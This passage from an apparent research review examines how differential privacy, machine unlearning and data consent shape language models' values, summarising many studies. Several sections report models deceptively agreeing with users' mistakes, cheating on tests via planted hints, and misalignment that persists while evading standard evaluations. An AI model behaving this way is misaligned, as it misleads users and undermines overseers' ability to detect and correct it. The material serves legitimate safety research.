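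The toxicity scores are harder to explain. Among the private models, the gap was smallest at ε = 3, where the noise is greatest. Srivastava and colleagues argue that noise more easily drowns out texts that go against stereotypes because they are rarer, but that would make the gap largest at ε = 3. Clipping could be responsible instead, since all three private models used the same clipping limit. The team also used batches of only 16 records, and DP works poorly with batches that small.

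Adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence about a man or a woman to the data reduced the extra gender bias. Sentences about female doctors, for example, became as common as sentences about male doctors. This helps because it gives the rarer association more records.

Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, come closest to testing whether private pretraining changes the attitudes a model expresses. They compared the privately pretrained VaultGemma with two ordinary Gemma models. VaultGemma showed less bias in the probabilities it gave to stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. But this didn't reliably predict less bias in the other tests, in which the models continued prompts about different groups, predicted people's income, credit risk or reoffending, and answered questions that invited a prejudiced guess.

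VaultGemma's lower bias on the first test may also reflect weaker learning, because a model that has learned less about language will have picked up fewer stereotypes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DP either, because one of the ordinary models was the same size but from a newer family, and the other was from the same family but twice as large. That would require a copy of VaultGemma trained the same way but without clipping or noise.

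### Learning preferences in private

Developers could also apply DP to the later stages of training, when a model learns how people want it to behave. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with three sizes of GPT-2. They used DP in supervised fine-tuning, in training a reward model on human preferences, and in reinforcement learning. The reward model had to be private because every later update would depend on it and could leak the preferences.

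In their simpler task, the model had to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The largest model's average reward rose from −0.24 before training to 3.20 after training with ε = 4, almost as high as the 3.32 it reached without DP. Even when the opening of a review said the reviewer disliked an actor, the private model praised the film.

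The models also had to summarise Reddit posts in the way people preferred, and privacy lowered their scores more on this task. The smallest model scored 0.68 with ε = 4 and 1.53 without DP. Part of that difference may come from the data, since Wu and colleagues split the dataset so that no record appeared in more than one private stage.

These results show that a model can learn a widely shared preference under DP, but not what happens to preferences that few people hold. If most annotators like short summaries and a few want every caveat included, the average reward could stay high even if the model completely ignored the few. The same procedure could also teach a bad preference. With a reward for hostile reviews, it would presumably have taught hostility and protected the reviewers' privacy just as well.

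Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, report that DPO outperformed PPO under DP, and that Llama-8B did as well with ε = 3 as without privacy. These results are weaker evidence, partly because the model scored higher at ε = 0, where it should have learned nothing from the data, than at ε = 1. The paper also gives two different accounts of how the team calculated the privacy loss. Its algorithm clips the gradient of the whole batch, so it wouldn't produce the head count described above.

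Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, applied DP to dispositions that matter more for AI safety, including sycophancy, willingness to accept correction and attitudes to being shut down. They changed the model's internal calculations while it was answering, rather than its weights. For each disposition, they collected between 290 and 1,000 questions, each with one answer that showed the disposition and one that did not. They built a steering vector from these answers much as in preventive steering, but clipped the differences before averaging them and then added noise.

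Private steering worked about as well as ordinary steering on most of the models. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated Llama 2's willingness to accept correction at 4.7 out of 10 without steering, 4.9 with ordinary steering and 5.4 with private steering. The team suggests that noise sometimes improves the steering direction by chance. The method can make a model more sycophantic or more willing to accept correction, depending on which examples the developer supplies.

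The same amount of noise also gave stronger privacy with more examples, because each example has less influence on a larger average. For five layers of the model, the total ε was 2.0 with 1,000 pairs and 6.6 with 290. A disposition that is clear in many examples is therefore easy to learn privately.

### Emergent misalignment under differential privacy

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether differential privacy (DP) prevents emergent misalignment or how it changes a model's values across a broad range of situations. Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences against emergent misalignment, but not DP.

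The group limit gives little reason to expect DP to help. In a typical experiment, thousands of training examples share the same fault, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice. Clipping limits how much each example contributes, but the contributions all point in a similar direction, so they still add up. DP should work better against a handful of bad examples in a large, otherwise harmless dataset, because the good examples would outnumber them.

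Noise slows learning, so the private model might behave better in a test only because it had learned less. As with the learning-rate schedules, a fair test would compare the private model with an ordinary one that has learned the narrow task equally well. It should also include a version with good examples, to check whether DP makes good dispositions harder to acquire.

### Whether a privately trained model respects privacy

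Training a model with privacy protections can make it respect people's privacy to some extent, because it becomes less likely to reveal what was in its training data. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma, which was trained with such protections, the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

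Training with differential privacy (DP) limits what a model can reveal about its training data, but it doesn't show whether the model can keep a secret. Suppose an office assistant built on such a model can read an employee's email. A colleague asks the assistant why the employee was away last week, and her inbox contains a letter from a clinic. DP in training places no limit on what the model does with the letter, because the letter is an input rather than training data.

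Deciding what to say requires judging what is appropriate in the situation. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, a standard she calls contextual integrity. A nurse may share a patient's diagnosis with a doctor, for example, but not with the patient's employer. The benchmarks ConfAIde and PrivacyLens apply this idea to language models by testing whether a model reveals private details where it should not.

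Recognising a privacy problem isn't enough to prevent a leak either. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests models that take speech as input, and it measures separately how often they detect a privacy problem and how often they leak the information. On clear English recordings, Kimi-Audio detected 77% of the problems in both the benchmark's hard privacy and soft privacy categories, but it leaked information in 62% of the hard privacy cases and only 13% of the soft privacy cases.

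A model can also invade someone's privacy even if its training data contains no secrets. The blogger isaacyclai, who wrote an undergraduate thesis on private training, points out that AI agents can identify anonymous writers by matching their posts with profiles on other sites. Training a model with DP would not prevent this. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) cites a case in which a language model inferred that a person probably lived in Melbourne because they mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn". The link between hook turns and Melbourne is common knowledge, which DP is meant to let a model learn.

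The same reasoning applies to norms about privacy. Many texts say that doctors should keep patients' secrets, so a private model can learn that norm. A custom that only a small community follows, such as not naming people who have recently died, may appear in too few records for the model to learn it. So although DP protects the community's records, it could make a model worse at respecting the community's wishes.

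Testing the inference directly would require comparing two assistants in the same situations involving other people's secrets. Both would have the same later training, but one would be built on a privately trained base model and the other on an ordinary one. VaultGemma can't settle the question as it stands because Google released it as a base model, without training it to act as an assistant.

### How privacy techniques can justify collecting more data

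Privacy techniques may seem to make a model legitimate even if they don't change its values. Yew and colleagues argue that companies can use these techniques to gather more data and build surveillance systems, even if the techniques work exactly as promised. They object that many privacy laws apply only to data that can identify someone, so a company that never holds such data in readable form may escape the duties those laws impose.

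In 2018, for example, Mastercard sold Google data about customers' purchases so that Google could see whether its online advertisements led to sales in shops. A Google spokesperson said that encryption prevented both companies from seeing personally identifiable information about each other's users. Yew and colleagues argue that the arrangement still extended consumer tracking from the internet into physical shops. Without encryption, concerns about security and commercial secrecy might have stopped the companies from linking their data.

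Federated learning and homomorphic encryption can also make it unclear who is responsible for what a model learned from people's data, so people may find it harder to hold anyone to account. In federated learning, users' own devices process the data, so European law might treat the users as the ones in charge of processing it. With homomorphic encryption, a cloud company can say that it only handled data it couldn't read.

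Yew and colleagues accept some uses of these techniques. For example, employers in Boston used secure computation to study pay gaps by race and gender without revealing their wage data to each other, and everyone involved knew in advance what the study would calculate. To prevent abuses elsewhere, Yew and colleagues suggest technical limits on how often, for how long and for which calculations a company may use the data. They also propose a legal duty towards the people a system affects, including those whose data was never used to train it.

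If this criticism is right, a company can follow the law and still lack a rightful claim to the data behind its model. Encryption could also affect the model's values by changing which data it trains on. It may leave the updates for a given dataset unchanged, but the training text will differ if encryption persuades a hospital or a messaging company to supply records it would otherwise have withheld. Private messages might teach the model more about how friends comfort each other, or about how people bully and deceive.

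## Machine unlearning and what it does to values

Differential privacy limits how much a single record can affect a model during training, whereas machine unlearning tries to remove something a finished model has already learned. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work aimed to help developers comply with the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Researchers later used the same word for making a model forget how to help build weapons, write toxic text or imitate an artist's style. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the word now covers two different problems, and they define each one.

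### Two definitions

Untraining removes the influence of particular examples. Write *D* for the training data, *S* for the examples to remove (the forget set) and *A*(*D*) for the weights that training on *D* produces. The simplest way to untrain is to start again and train on everything except *S*. That is expensive for a large model, so a developer may instead use a method *U* that edits the existing weights. The edit counts as untraining if, for every set *R* of possible weights,

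$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

Here ε and δ have the same role as in differential privacy. If both are zero, any given result is as likely after editing as after retraining. The definition compares probabilities because even two retraining runs end with different weights if their random seeds differ.

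Unlearning removes a whole behaviour or concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. Let *S*<sub>full</sub> contain every example in *D* that expresses the behaviour. The developer supplies only *S*, but the edited model should be indistinguishable from one that trained on none of *S*<sub>full</sub>:

$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}})$$

The two aims are the same if *S* contains every example of the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the usual case, where it doesn't, with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set consists of two circles and a star, and the remaining data has many more circles but few stars. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the remaining data, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong.

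Untraining and unlearning also need different tests. To check untraining, an auditor can try to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the withdrawn examples, although the work on forging showed that the weights alone aren't enough to determine this. Passing such a test is little evidence of unlearning, because the model may still retain everything the examples had in common with the rest of the data.

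Perfect untraining, by definition, produces the model that training without the removed examples would have produced, so any change in the model's values comes from the change in data. As with the licensed and pirated books, the developer's reason for removing the examples doesn't affect the weights.

### When ten authors withdraw

Suppose 1,000 documents in a training set say that people should not read each other's letters. Ten authors withdraw one document each, and the developer makes the model unlearn those ten documents. The model still learns the norm from the other 990. As a rough illustration, if another 200 documents reject the norm and the model endorses it in proportion to the documents on each side, the withdrawal lowers its rate of endorsement from 83.3% (1,000 of 1,200) to 83.2% (990 of 1,190).

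The ten documents would matter much more if no others expressed the norm, as might be the case for a small community's custom. Untraining them could then remove the norm entirely, which would make the model better or worse depending on the norm.

Unlearning the norm is a different aim. The developer would treat the ten documents as samples and would succeed only if the model ended up like one that had never seen any of the 1,000. The authors asked only that the developer stop using their words, and they might be dismayed by a model that had become indifferent to other people's letters. Developers choose to unlearn a norm because of how doing so will affect the model's behaviour, and they choose a reward for the same reason.

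In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) ran an experiment with a similar structure, using bad medical advice in place of a norm. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad advice and an equal number of ordinary chat examples, which caused emergent misalignment. He then repeated the training after deleting a random share of the bad answers, and again after replacing those same answers with correct ones. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that a judge model rated as misaligned, across 56 open questions.

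| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice barely helped, because the other half taught the same thing. The comparison puts deletion at a slight disadvantage because every run took the same number of steps. The remaining bad answers came up more often, so deleting half of the bad advice cut the model's exposure to it by only about a third. Correction still had a far larger effect, including on a second model and with financial advice.

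The added content reduced misalignment, which fell to 22.7% when Epifano deleted nothing and added careful answers to questions about bicycles, pets and home repairs. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their advice did not reduce it.

In practice, nobody can list every document that teaches a model something. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test with 50 facts, for which annotators had marked the supporting documents. Removing all the marked documents and retraining lowered the model's accuracy on the facts by only 9 percentage points. Removing the documents found by a keyword search lowered it by 15 points, although these included only 76% of the marked ones. Most of the documents that mattered were ones a person would not have chosen, and some of them taught the general pattern of an answer rather than the fact itself.

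A disposition is probably harder to trace than a fact. Lee and colleagues, cited by Epifano, studied seven behaviours that Olmo 3 acquired in supervised fine-tuning. For six of them, removing the documents that attribution methods ranked as most responsible worked no better than removing documents at random. Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning only for behaviours for which a well-defined set of examples exists. They exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model may learn from many different examples. A broad value such as kindness may well be excluded for the same reason.

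### Why approximate methods do more than delete

Most unlearning methods avoid retraining, and their shortcuts can change a model in ways that retraining without the deleted data would not. For example, suppose a model with a single weight trains on nine examples with label 1 and one with label 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The weight ends at the average label, 1.1. Without the example with label 2, it would have ended at 1.0, so perfect untraining should move it there.

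A common shortcut is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual step so that the loss on the forget set rises. In this example, it pushes the weight away from 2. The weight passes 1.0 and keeps going, because the loss on the tenth example can always rise further. To prevent this, developers usually add a term that preserves performance on the other examples. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\tfrac{9}{2}(w-1)^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w-2)^2$$

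where λ sets how strongly the method pushes for forgetting. The minimum lies at

$$w = \frac{9 - 2\lambda}{9 - \lambda}$$

The weight ends at 0.875 if λ is 1 and at 0.5 if λ is 3. It ends at 1.0 only if λ is 0, which amounts to retraining on the nine examples. An approximate method like this trains the model again with its own objective, so part of any change in the model comes from that objective.

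The overshoot matters more in a language model because the same weights serve many purposes. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) explains that reversed gradients disrupt unrelated knowledge and abilities along with the target.

Another family of methods, representation misdirection, works on the model's internal states. When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes its internal state **h** towards a shifted version of the original state:

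$$\big\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta - (\mathbf{h}_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathbf{v}) \big\rVert^2$$

A second term keeps the states for other text unchanged. The vector **v** is usually random, to scramble what the model knew. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with vectors that represent a concept, such as the difference between true and false answers. The paper used this method to make Zephyr-7B, a chat model, forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security.

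With a random vector, the model's score on the hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, barely changed, from 39.0% to 38.4%. With the truth vector, the hazard score fell to 28.2% and TruthfulQA accuracy rose to 44.9%. Removing the truth direction from the model's internal states, instead of adding it, lowered the hazard score to 32.9% and TruthfulQA accuracy to 26.1%. Another vector made the model mistake many more negative film reviews for positive ones.

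All of these runs trained the model to forget the same material. The change in truthfulness came from the vector Dang and colleagues chose, which had nothing to do with biology or computer security. They describe the effect as either a tool or a hidden risk.

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made two chat models unlearn their refusals of requests in a domain labelled safety, then measured refusals in other domains. The table shows the refusal scores for requests about bias.

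| Model | Before | After unlearning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After unlearning with retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.5 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 | 62.0 | 34.5 | 70.0 |

The retained examples were refusals from the other domains, and they restored part of what the models had lost. Unlearning did more collateral damage than fine-tuning in Mistral and less in Qwen, so neither method is reliably safer. The damage also depends on the domain. Mistral still scored 94.5 on bias after unlearning its refusals about cybersecurity.

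Refusal is a limited measure of values. A model that stops refusing questions about religion may give prejudiced answers or fair ones, and its refusal score would be the same either way. The unlearning also had its own objective, since Mushtaq and colleagues set out to obtain compliance with requests the models used to refuse. Compliance spread further than intended, but that is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer only wanted to delete someone's data.

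### Unlearning deception

Barez and colleagues argue that developers can't reliably change a model's values by removing targeted knowledge, because those values emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole. For example, removing knowledge wouldn't fix a model that deceptively agrees with a user's mistake about where Concorde was built. The model still needs to know the right answer, and the developer has to remove its habit of saying something else under pressure.

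In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to do this with two reasoning models of 32 billion weights, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1. In most of their examples, they asked a factual question once on its own and once with an instruction to please a user who had already given a wrong answer. They kept the cases in which the model answered the question correctly on its own but agreed with the mistake when told to please the user.

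One method trained each model to respond under pressure as it had responded without pressure. This nearly eliminated the deception, but it also taught the models to ignore their instructions more generally, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. After this training, R1 kept 2 of the 30 secrets it was told to keep, down from 28, and followed 55% of the harmless instructions in its system prompt, down from 82%. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect the damage.

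The paper's own method, PACT, uses the same honest answers but starts the model's reasoning with a short passage in which the model notes the pressure and declines to give in to it. It also trains on examples of harmless instructions that the model should still follow. The rate of judged deception fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1 and from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ. R1 kept 25 of the 30 secrets, and QwQ kept 28.

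PACT made the models more honest because Tang and Khanna selected honest answers for them to imitate. Ten steps of training on the deceptive answers instead undid the improvement, raising the share of answers automatically counted as deceptive from 6.8% to 78.6% in R1 and from 2.9% to 59.3% in QwQ. Ten steps of similar training made the original models deceptive on fewer than half of the questions they had previously answered honestly. This suggests that PACT mostly suppressed the habit of deceiving, since a model that had never learned to deceive should not learn to more easily than the original did.

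Tang and Khanna made the change more durable by simulating such attacks during training. When they applied this to the simpler method, it kept the count at 4.0% in QwQ after ten steps, but the protection failed after 25 steps, and the model's reasoning mentioned the user even less often than before.

### How long suppression lasts

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of correcting a model that already misbehaves. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to open questions were misaligned. After correcting it, they trained it on insecure code again to see how quickly the misalignment returned.

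| Method | Misaligned answers after correction | After 18,000 more insecure examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | Under 2% |

PEARL is the paper's own form of reinforcement learning. For some training answers, it gives the corrected model the beginning of a response from the misaligned model and rewards it for recovering from there. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides little practice at this, because a model that has started to behave well rarely produces such beginnings.

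PEARL's effect was less durable against a narrower fault. He and colleagues also trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. PEARL reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B to 2.0%, but training on 2,000 further examples of cheating raised it to 21.8%. With supervised fine-tuning instead of PEARL, cheating rose from 5.9% to 35.5%. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the effect of supervised fine-tuning was more durable than PEARL's.

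Gradient ascent, the only method in the comparison aimed directly at making the model forget the bad examples, did badly. It left GPT-OSS-20B cheating 44.7% of the time. It nearly eliminated cheating in Qwen3-4B, but the model correctly answered only 0.7% of questions with hints, compared with 39.5% of those without. The successful methods trained the models on what to do instead, using example answers or a reward, so they shaped values through data and objective.

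A model can also pass the usual tests while some of the bad behaviour remains. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on a further 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour brought its misaligned answers close to zero on standard questions. With a system prompt about coding that resembled the original training data, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have missed most of this misalignment.

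Some fast recoveries may be artefacts of measurement, since *An Emergent Mirage* traced much of one such effect to response length. Epifano controlled for length when he repaired his misaligned medical model. After 107 steps of training on corrected medical answers, misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same number of steps on ordinary chat examples of similar length reduced it only to 14.9%. He did not test whether the repair survives further training.

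### Why the influence of examples does not add up

The ten authors assumed in their arithmetic that each document has a small, separate effect and that these effects add up. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where this assumption fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an American bird name that fell out of use after the 1830s. The model then answered Michael's general questions like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time. When the team added 20,000 similar examples in which users called James and Alice got names still in use, that figure rose to 71.9%. The model rarely answered other users this way.

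The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used inoculation prompting, training the model on answers that cheat a task's stated test under a system prompt that asked for cheating. After training on 970 such examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%, even though the model trained on far fewer cheating examples for the same number of steps. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

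Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the odd examples, the task (naming birds) always appears together with a trigger (the name Michael). Training can link the strange style to either, but tends to link it to the task because the task is the more prominent feature. Nobody is asking for bird names in ordinary conversation, so the style seldom appears there. The clean examples show the task without the style, which makes the trigger a better predictor of the style. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the selected examples similarly ruled out a broadly misaligned model, which was one of two solutions that fit the data.

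The regression gives the share of the trait that appears in conversations containing the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> is the number of odd examples, *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the odd ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use 50 and 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 odd examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated to the task, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at about 0.03.

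The effect of withdrawing a document therefore depends on what else is in the data. If the people who supplied the modern bird names withdrew them, the model would largely stop treating Michael as a nineteenth-century correspondent, even though their answers were ordinary. A developer who checked each document separately would have no reason to expect this. The definition of untraining still applies, because it compares whole training sets, but the number of documents withdrawn may be a poor guide to how much a model's values will change.

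Clarke and colleagues built their datasets to produce the effect and tested it mainly by fine-tuning two small language models. They did not test pretraining, where a norm usually appears in many contexts and no single trigger accompanies every example.

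## Consent and licences for training data

Asking for consent changes the data before a model trains on it, unlike unlearning, which happens after training. The effect on the model's values depends on whose texts are left out.

Suppose a share *p* of the texts on some question express a norm. Refusals remove a fraction *a* of those texts and a fraction *b* of the others. The norm's new share is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-b)}$$

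If refusals remove equal percentages of the texts that express a norm and those that don't, the norm's share of the data stays the same no matter how many owners refuse. But if half of the texts express the norm, and refusals remove 20% of those and 10% of the others, the share falls to about 47%.

The total loss of texts limits how far a norm's share can move. Losing 8% of the texts could move a share of 50% to anywhere between 46% and 54%, and losing 45% could move it to anywhere between 9% and 91%. Both losses are realistic. English web text shrinks by about 8% if developers respect the blocks that websites place on AI crawlers, the programs that download pages for training. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web text. The share could therefore move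 much further if developers honour terms of service than if they honour only crawler blocks.

### Who each kind of permission leaves out

Developers have several ways to get text that they may rightfully use, and each gives the decision to someone different.

| Route | Who decides | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Each rights holder, by agreeing | People who never hear from the developer or never reply |
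| Paid licence | Whoever can sell the rights, often a publisher | Writers with too little text to be worth a contract |
| Opt-out | The owner of a website | Sites whose owners object |
| Open licence | The rights holder, for any use | Most commercial books and journalism |
| Public domain | Copyright law | Nearly all recent books |

Opt-out systems treat a lack of objection as permission. They usually rely on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the crawlers that may not fetch its pages. The owner decides for everyone who writes on the site, so a forum member who objects to AI training can't block the crawlers herself.

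In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accept only open licences, which explicitly let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. They acknowledge that a rights holder who grants such a licence may not have considered language model training. They also warn of "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. Public-domain works involve no consent at all, because their copyright has expired or never existed, as with the writings of US federal employees.

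Developers often can't tell what permission they have to use training data. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, found that people who bundled hundreds of datasets often lost the records of where each text came from and what its creator intended. They argued that no complete system existed to track this information. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, addresses part of the problem by certifying developers who train only on data they own, have licensed or may otherwise use freely. It checks a developer's rights to the data but does not test how the model behaves.

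### What opt-outs change

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of opt-outs. From FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, they removed all sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, even those that had allowed crawling when the pages were collected. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and medicine. The overall mix barely changed, though the shares of news articles and science fell slightly and the share of personal blogs rose.

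The team then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. Also removing text from 1,158 news publishers cut the data by about another 4%, and the model trained on what remained averaged 42.6%.

The filtered model did noticeably worse at judging factual claims that people had rewritten to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that news articles help a model resist such claims. That could matter to users who want an honest assistant, although the test measures a model's knowledge rather than its honesty.

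The effect is small partly because refusals don't remove every copy. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a run of 50 tokens with text from the *New York Times* website, which had blocked crawlers. After filtering, 0.267% still did, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. A newspaper's facts and opinions can reach a model through such copies even when a developer respects the newspaper's block.

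### Models trained on openly licensed text

Some developers go further and use only text with an open licence or no copyright. The Common Pile contains eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, research papers and old books. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two versions of Comma, a model with seven billion weights. The version trained on one trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests.

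Comma was weaker on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that scores on this test depend on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. The version of Comma trained on two trillion tokens did especially well on a test of social common sense. One might have expected a lower score, because such writing is also where people describe how they treat their friends and families.

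Developers who all want permitted text can still build very different collections. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) aims to build on "positive legal rights and consent". Its rules exclude works whose licence requires people to share adaptations on the same terms, as Wikipedia's does, and its collection consists almost entirely of government documents. Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical small models on several open collections, and the model trained on their own data outperformed the one trained on KL3M on every test.

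Common Corpus, which has about two trillion tokens in many languages, differs even more from ordinary training data. It shares less than 2% of its pages with the most heavily represented sites in FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on it and tested them on grammar, choosing story endings, and understanding cause and effect. The models performed about as well as others of their size.

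These tests of Comma and the Common Corpus models cover knowledge, language, reasoning and, for Comma, code. They don't measure which considerations a model favours. Kandpal and colleagues also removed text that classifiers marked as toxic, so if Comma turned out to be unusually polite, the cause might be that filtering rather than the licences on its training data.

### Old prejudices in the public domain

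A collection of texts that are all cleared for use can contain worse attitudes than one that includes uncleared texts. Much of the cultural material in Common Corpus dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, because copyright on newer books hasn't expired. Langlais and colleagues warn that training on these texts would lead models to reproduce harmful language.

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) examined two million passages in nine languages from 13 of Common Corpus's historical collections. A language model, Llama 3.1, scored each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. Violence was the most common problem. For each kind of prejudice, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. On each of the five scales, at most 3% of passages received the highest score,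 which was for text that openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.

Those shares are small, but a model trained only on old books would also miss most of the later writing that argues against their prejudices. In the selection formula, copyright law removes a larger fraction of this later criticism than of the original insults.

Arnett and colleagues had to build a new toxicity classifier because a standard one, designed for modern web text, performed poorly on the old documents. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and was too sensitive to words such as "army". Lists of forbidden words would have caused similar problems, since in one set of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always meant a female dog.

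They attach a content warning to mildly toxic passages and have Llama 3.1 rewrite the worst ones. The rewriting improves the content but complicates the rights to it, because it is unclear whether anyone may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues avoid text written by language models for this reason.

Arnett and colleagues scored texts rather than models trained on them. Their results show that public-domain text contains prejudices a model could learn, but not how much of that prejudice a model would learn. The results also don't settle whether old books are worse overall than modern web pages, which contain plenty of hate speech too.

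### Apertus and its charter

Apertus is a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Its developers collected the robots.txt files of the largest web domains in January 2025 and applied them to pages going back to 2013 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The developers kept pages from any site whose robots.txt file they couldn't retrieve.

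The table compares the Apertus assistants with two OLMo 2 models, whose developers also published their training data, and two Llama models, whose training data Meta did not publish. BBQ tests for social bias in answers to questions, and ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises implied toxicity. HarmBench measures how often attempts to get harmful behaviour from a model succeed.

| Model | BBQ (higher is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) | HarmBench (lower is better) |
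|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.4 | 70.3 | 31.9 |
| Apertus 8B | 63.9 | 80.2 | 35.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 76.6 | 78.0 | 22.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.8 | 85.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 87.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 84.7 | 38.1 |

Respecting opt-outs gave Apertus no general advantage. It resisted harmful requests slightly better than Llama but worse than OLMo 2, and it recognised implied toxicity less well than either. On another test, only 0.2% of its continuations were toxic, compared with 0.4% or 0.5% for the other four models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had also removed the most toxic 5% of web documents in nine languages, which could by itself explain that result. The models also differ in their later training, and the team deliberately did not try to make Apertus resistant to users who try to trick it.

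They also ran a more controlled test of licences. Starting from the same partly trained 8-billion-weight model, they fine-tuned one copy on a standard set of instructions and another on the same set without the examples whose licences they considered too restrictive. The copy trained on the filtered set scored higher on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions (51.8% against 48.6%), but lower on average across all tests (41.7% against 44.3%). Licence filtering can therefore change how a model answers. The change came from losing particular examples, and a different licence rule might have removed the ones that helped.

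For contested moral and political questions, the team set out the values it wanted in the Swiss AI Charter, whose 11 articles cover matters such as preventing harm, keeping humans in control and respecting people's choices and privacy. A language model, Qwen3-32B, scored answers to 72,698 controversial prompts on a scale of 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, and training favoured the high-scoring answers. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97.3% of those who took a position on an article agreed that chatbots should follow it.

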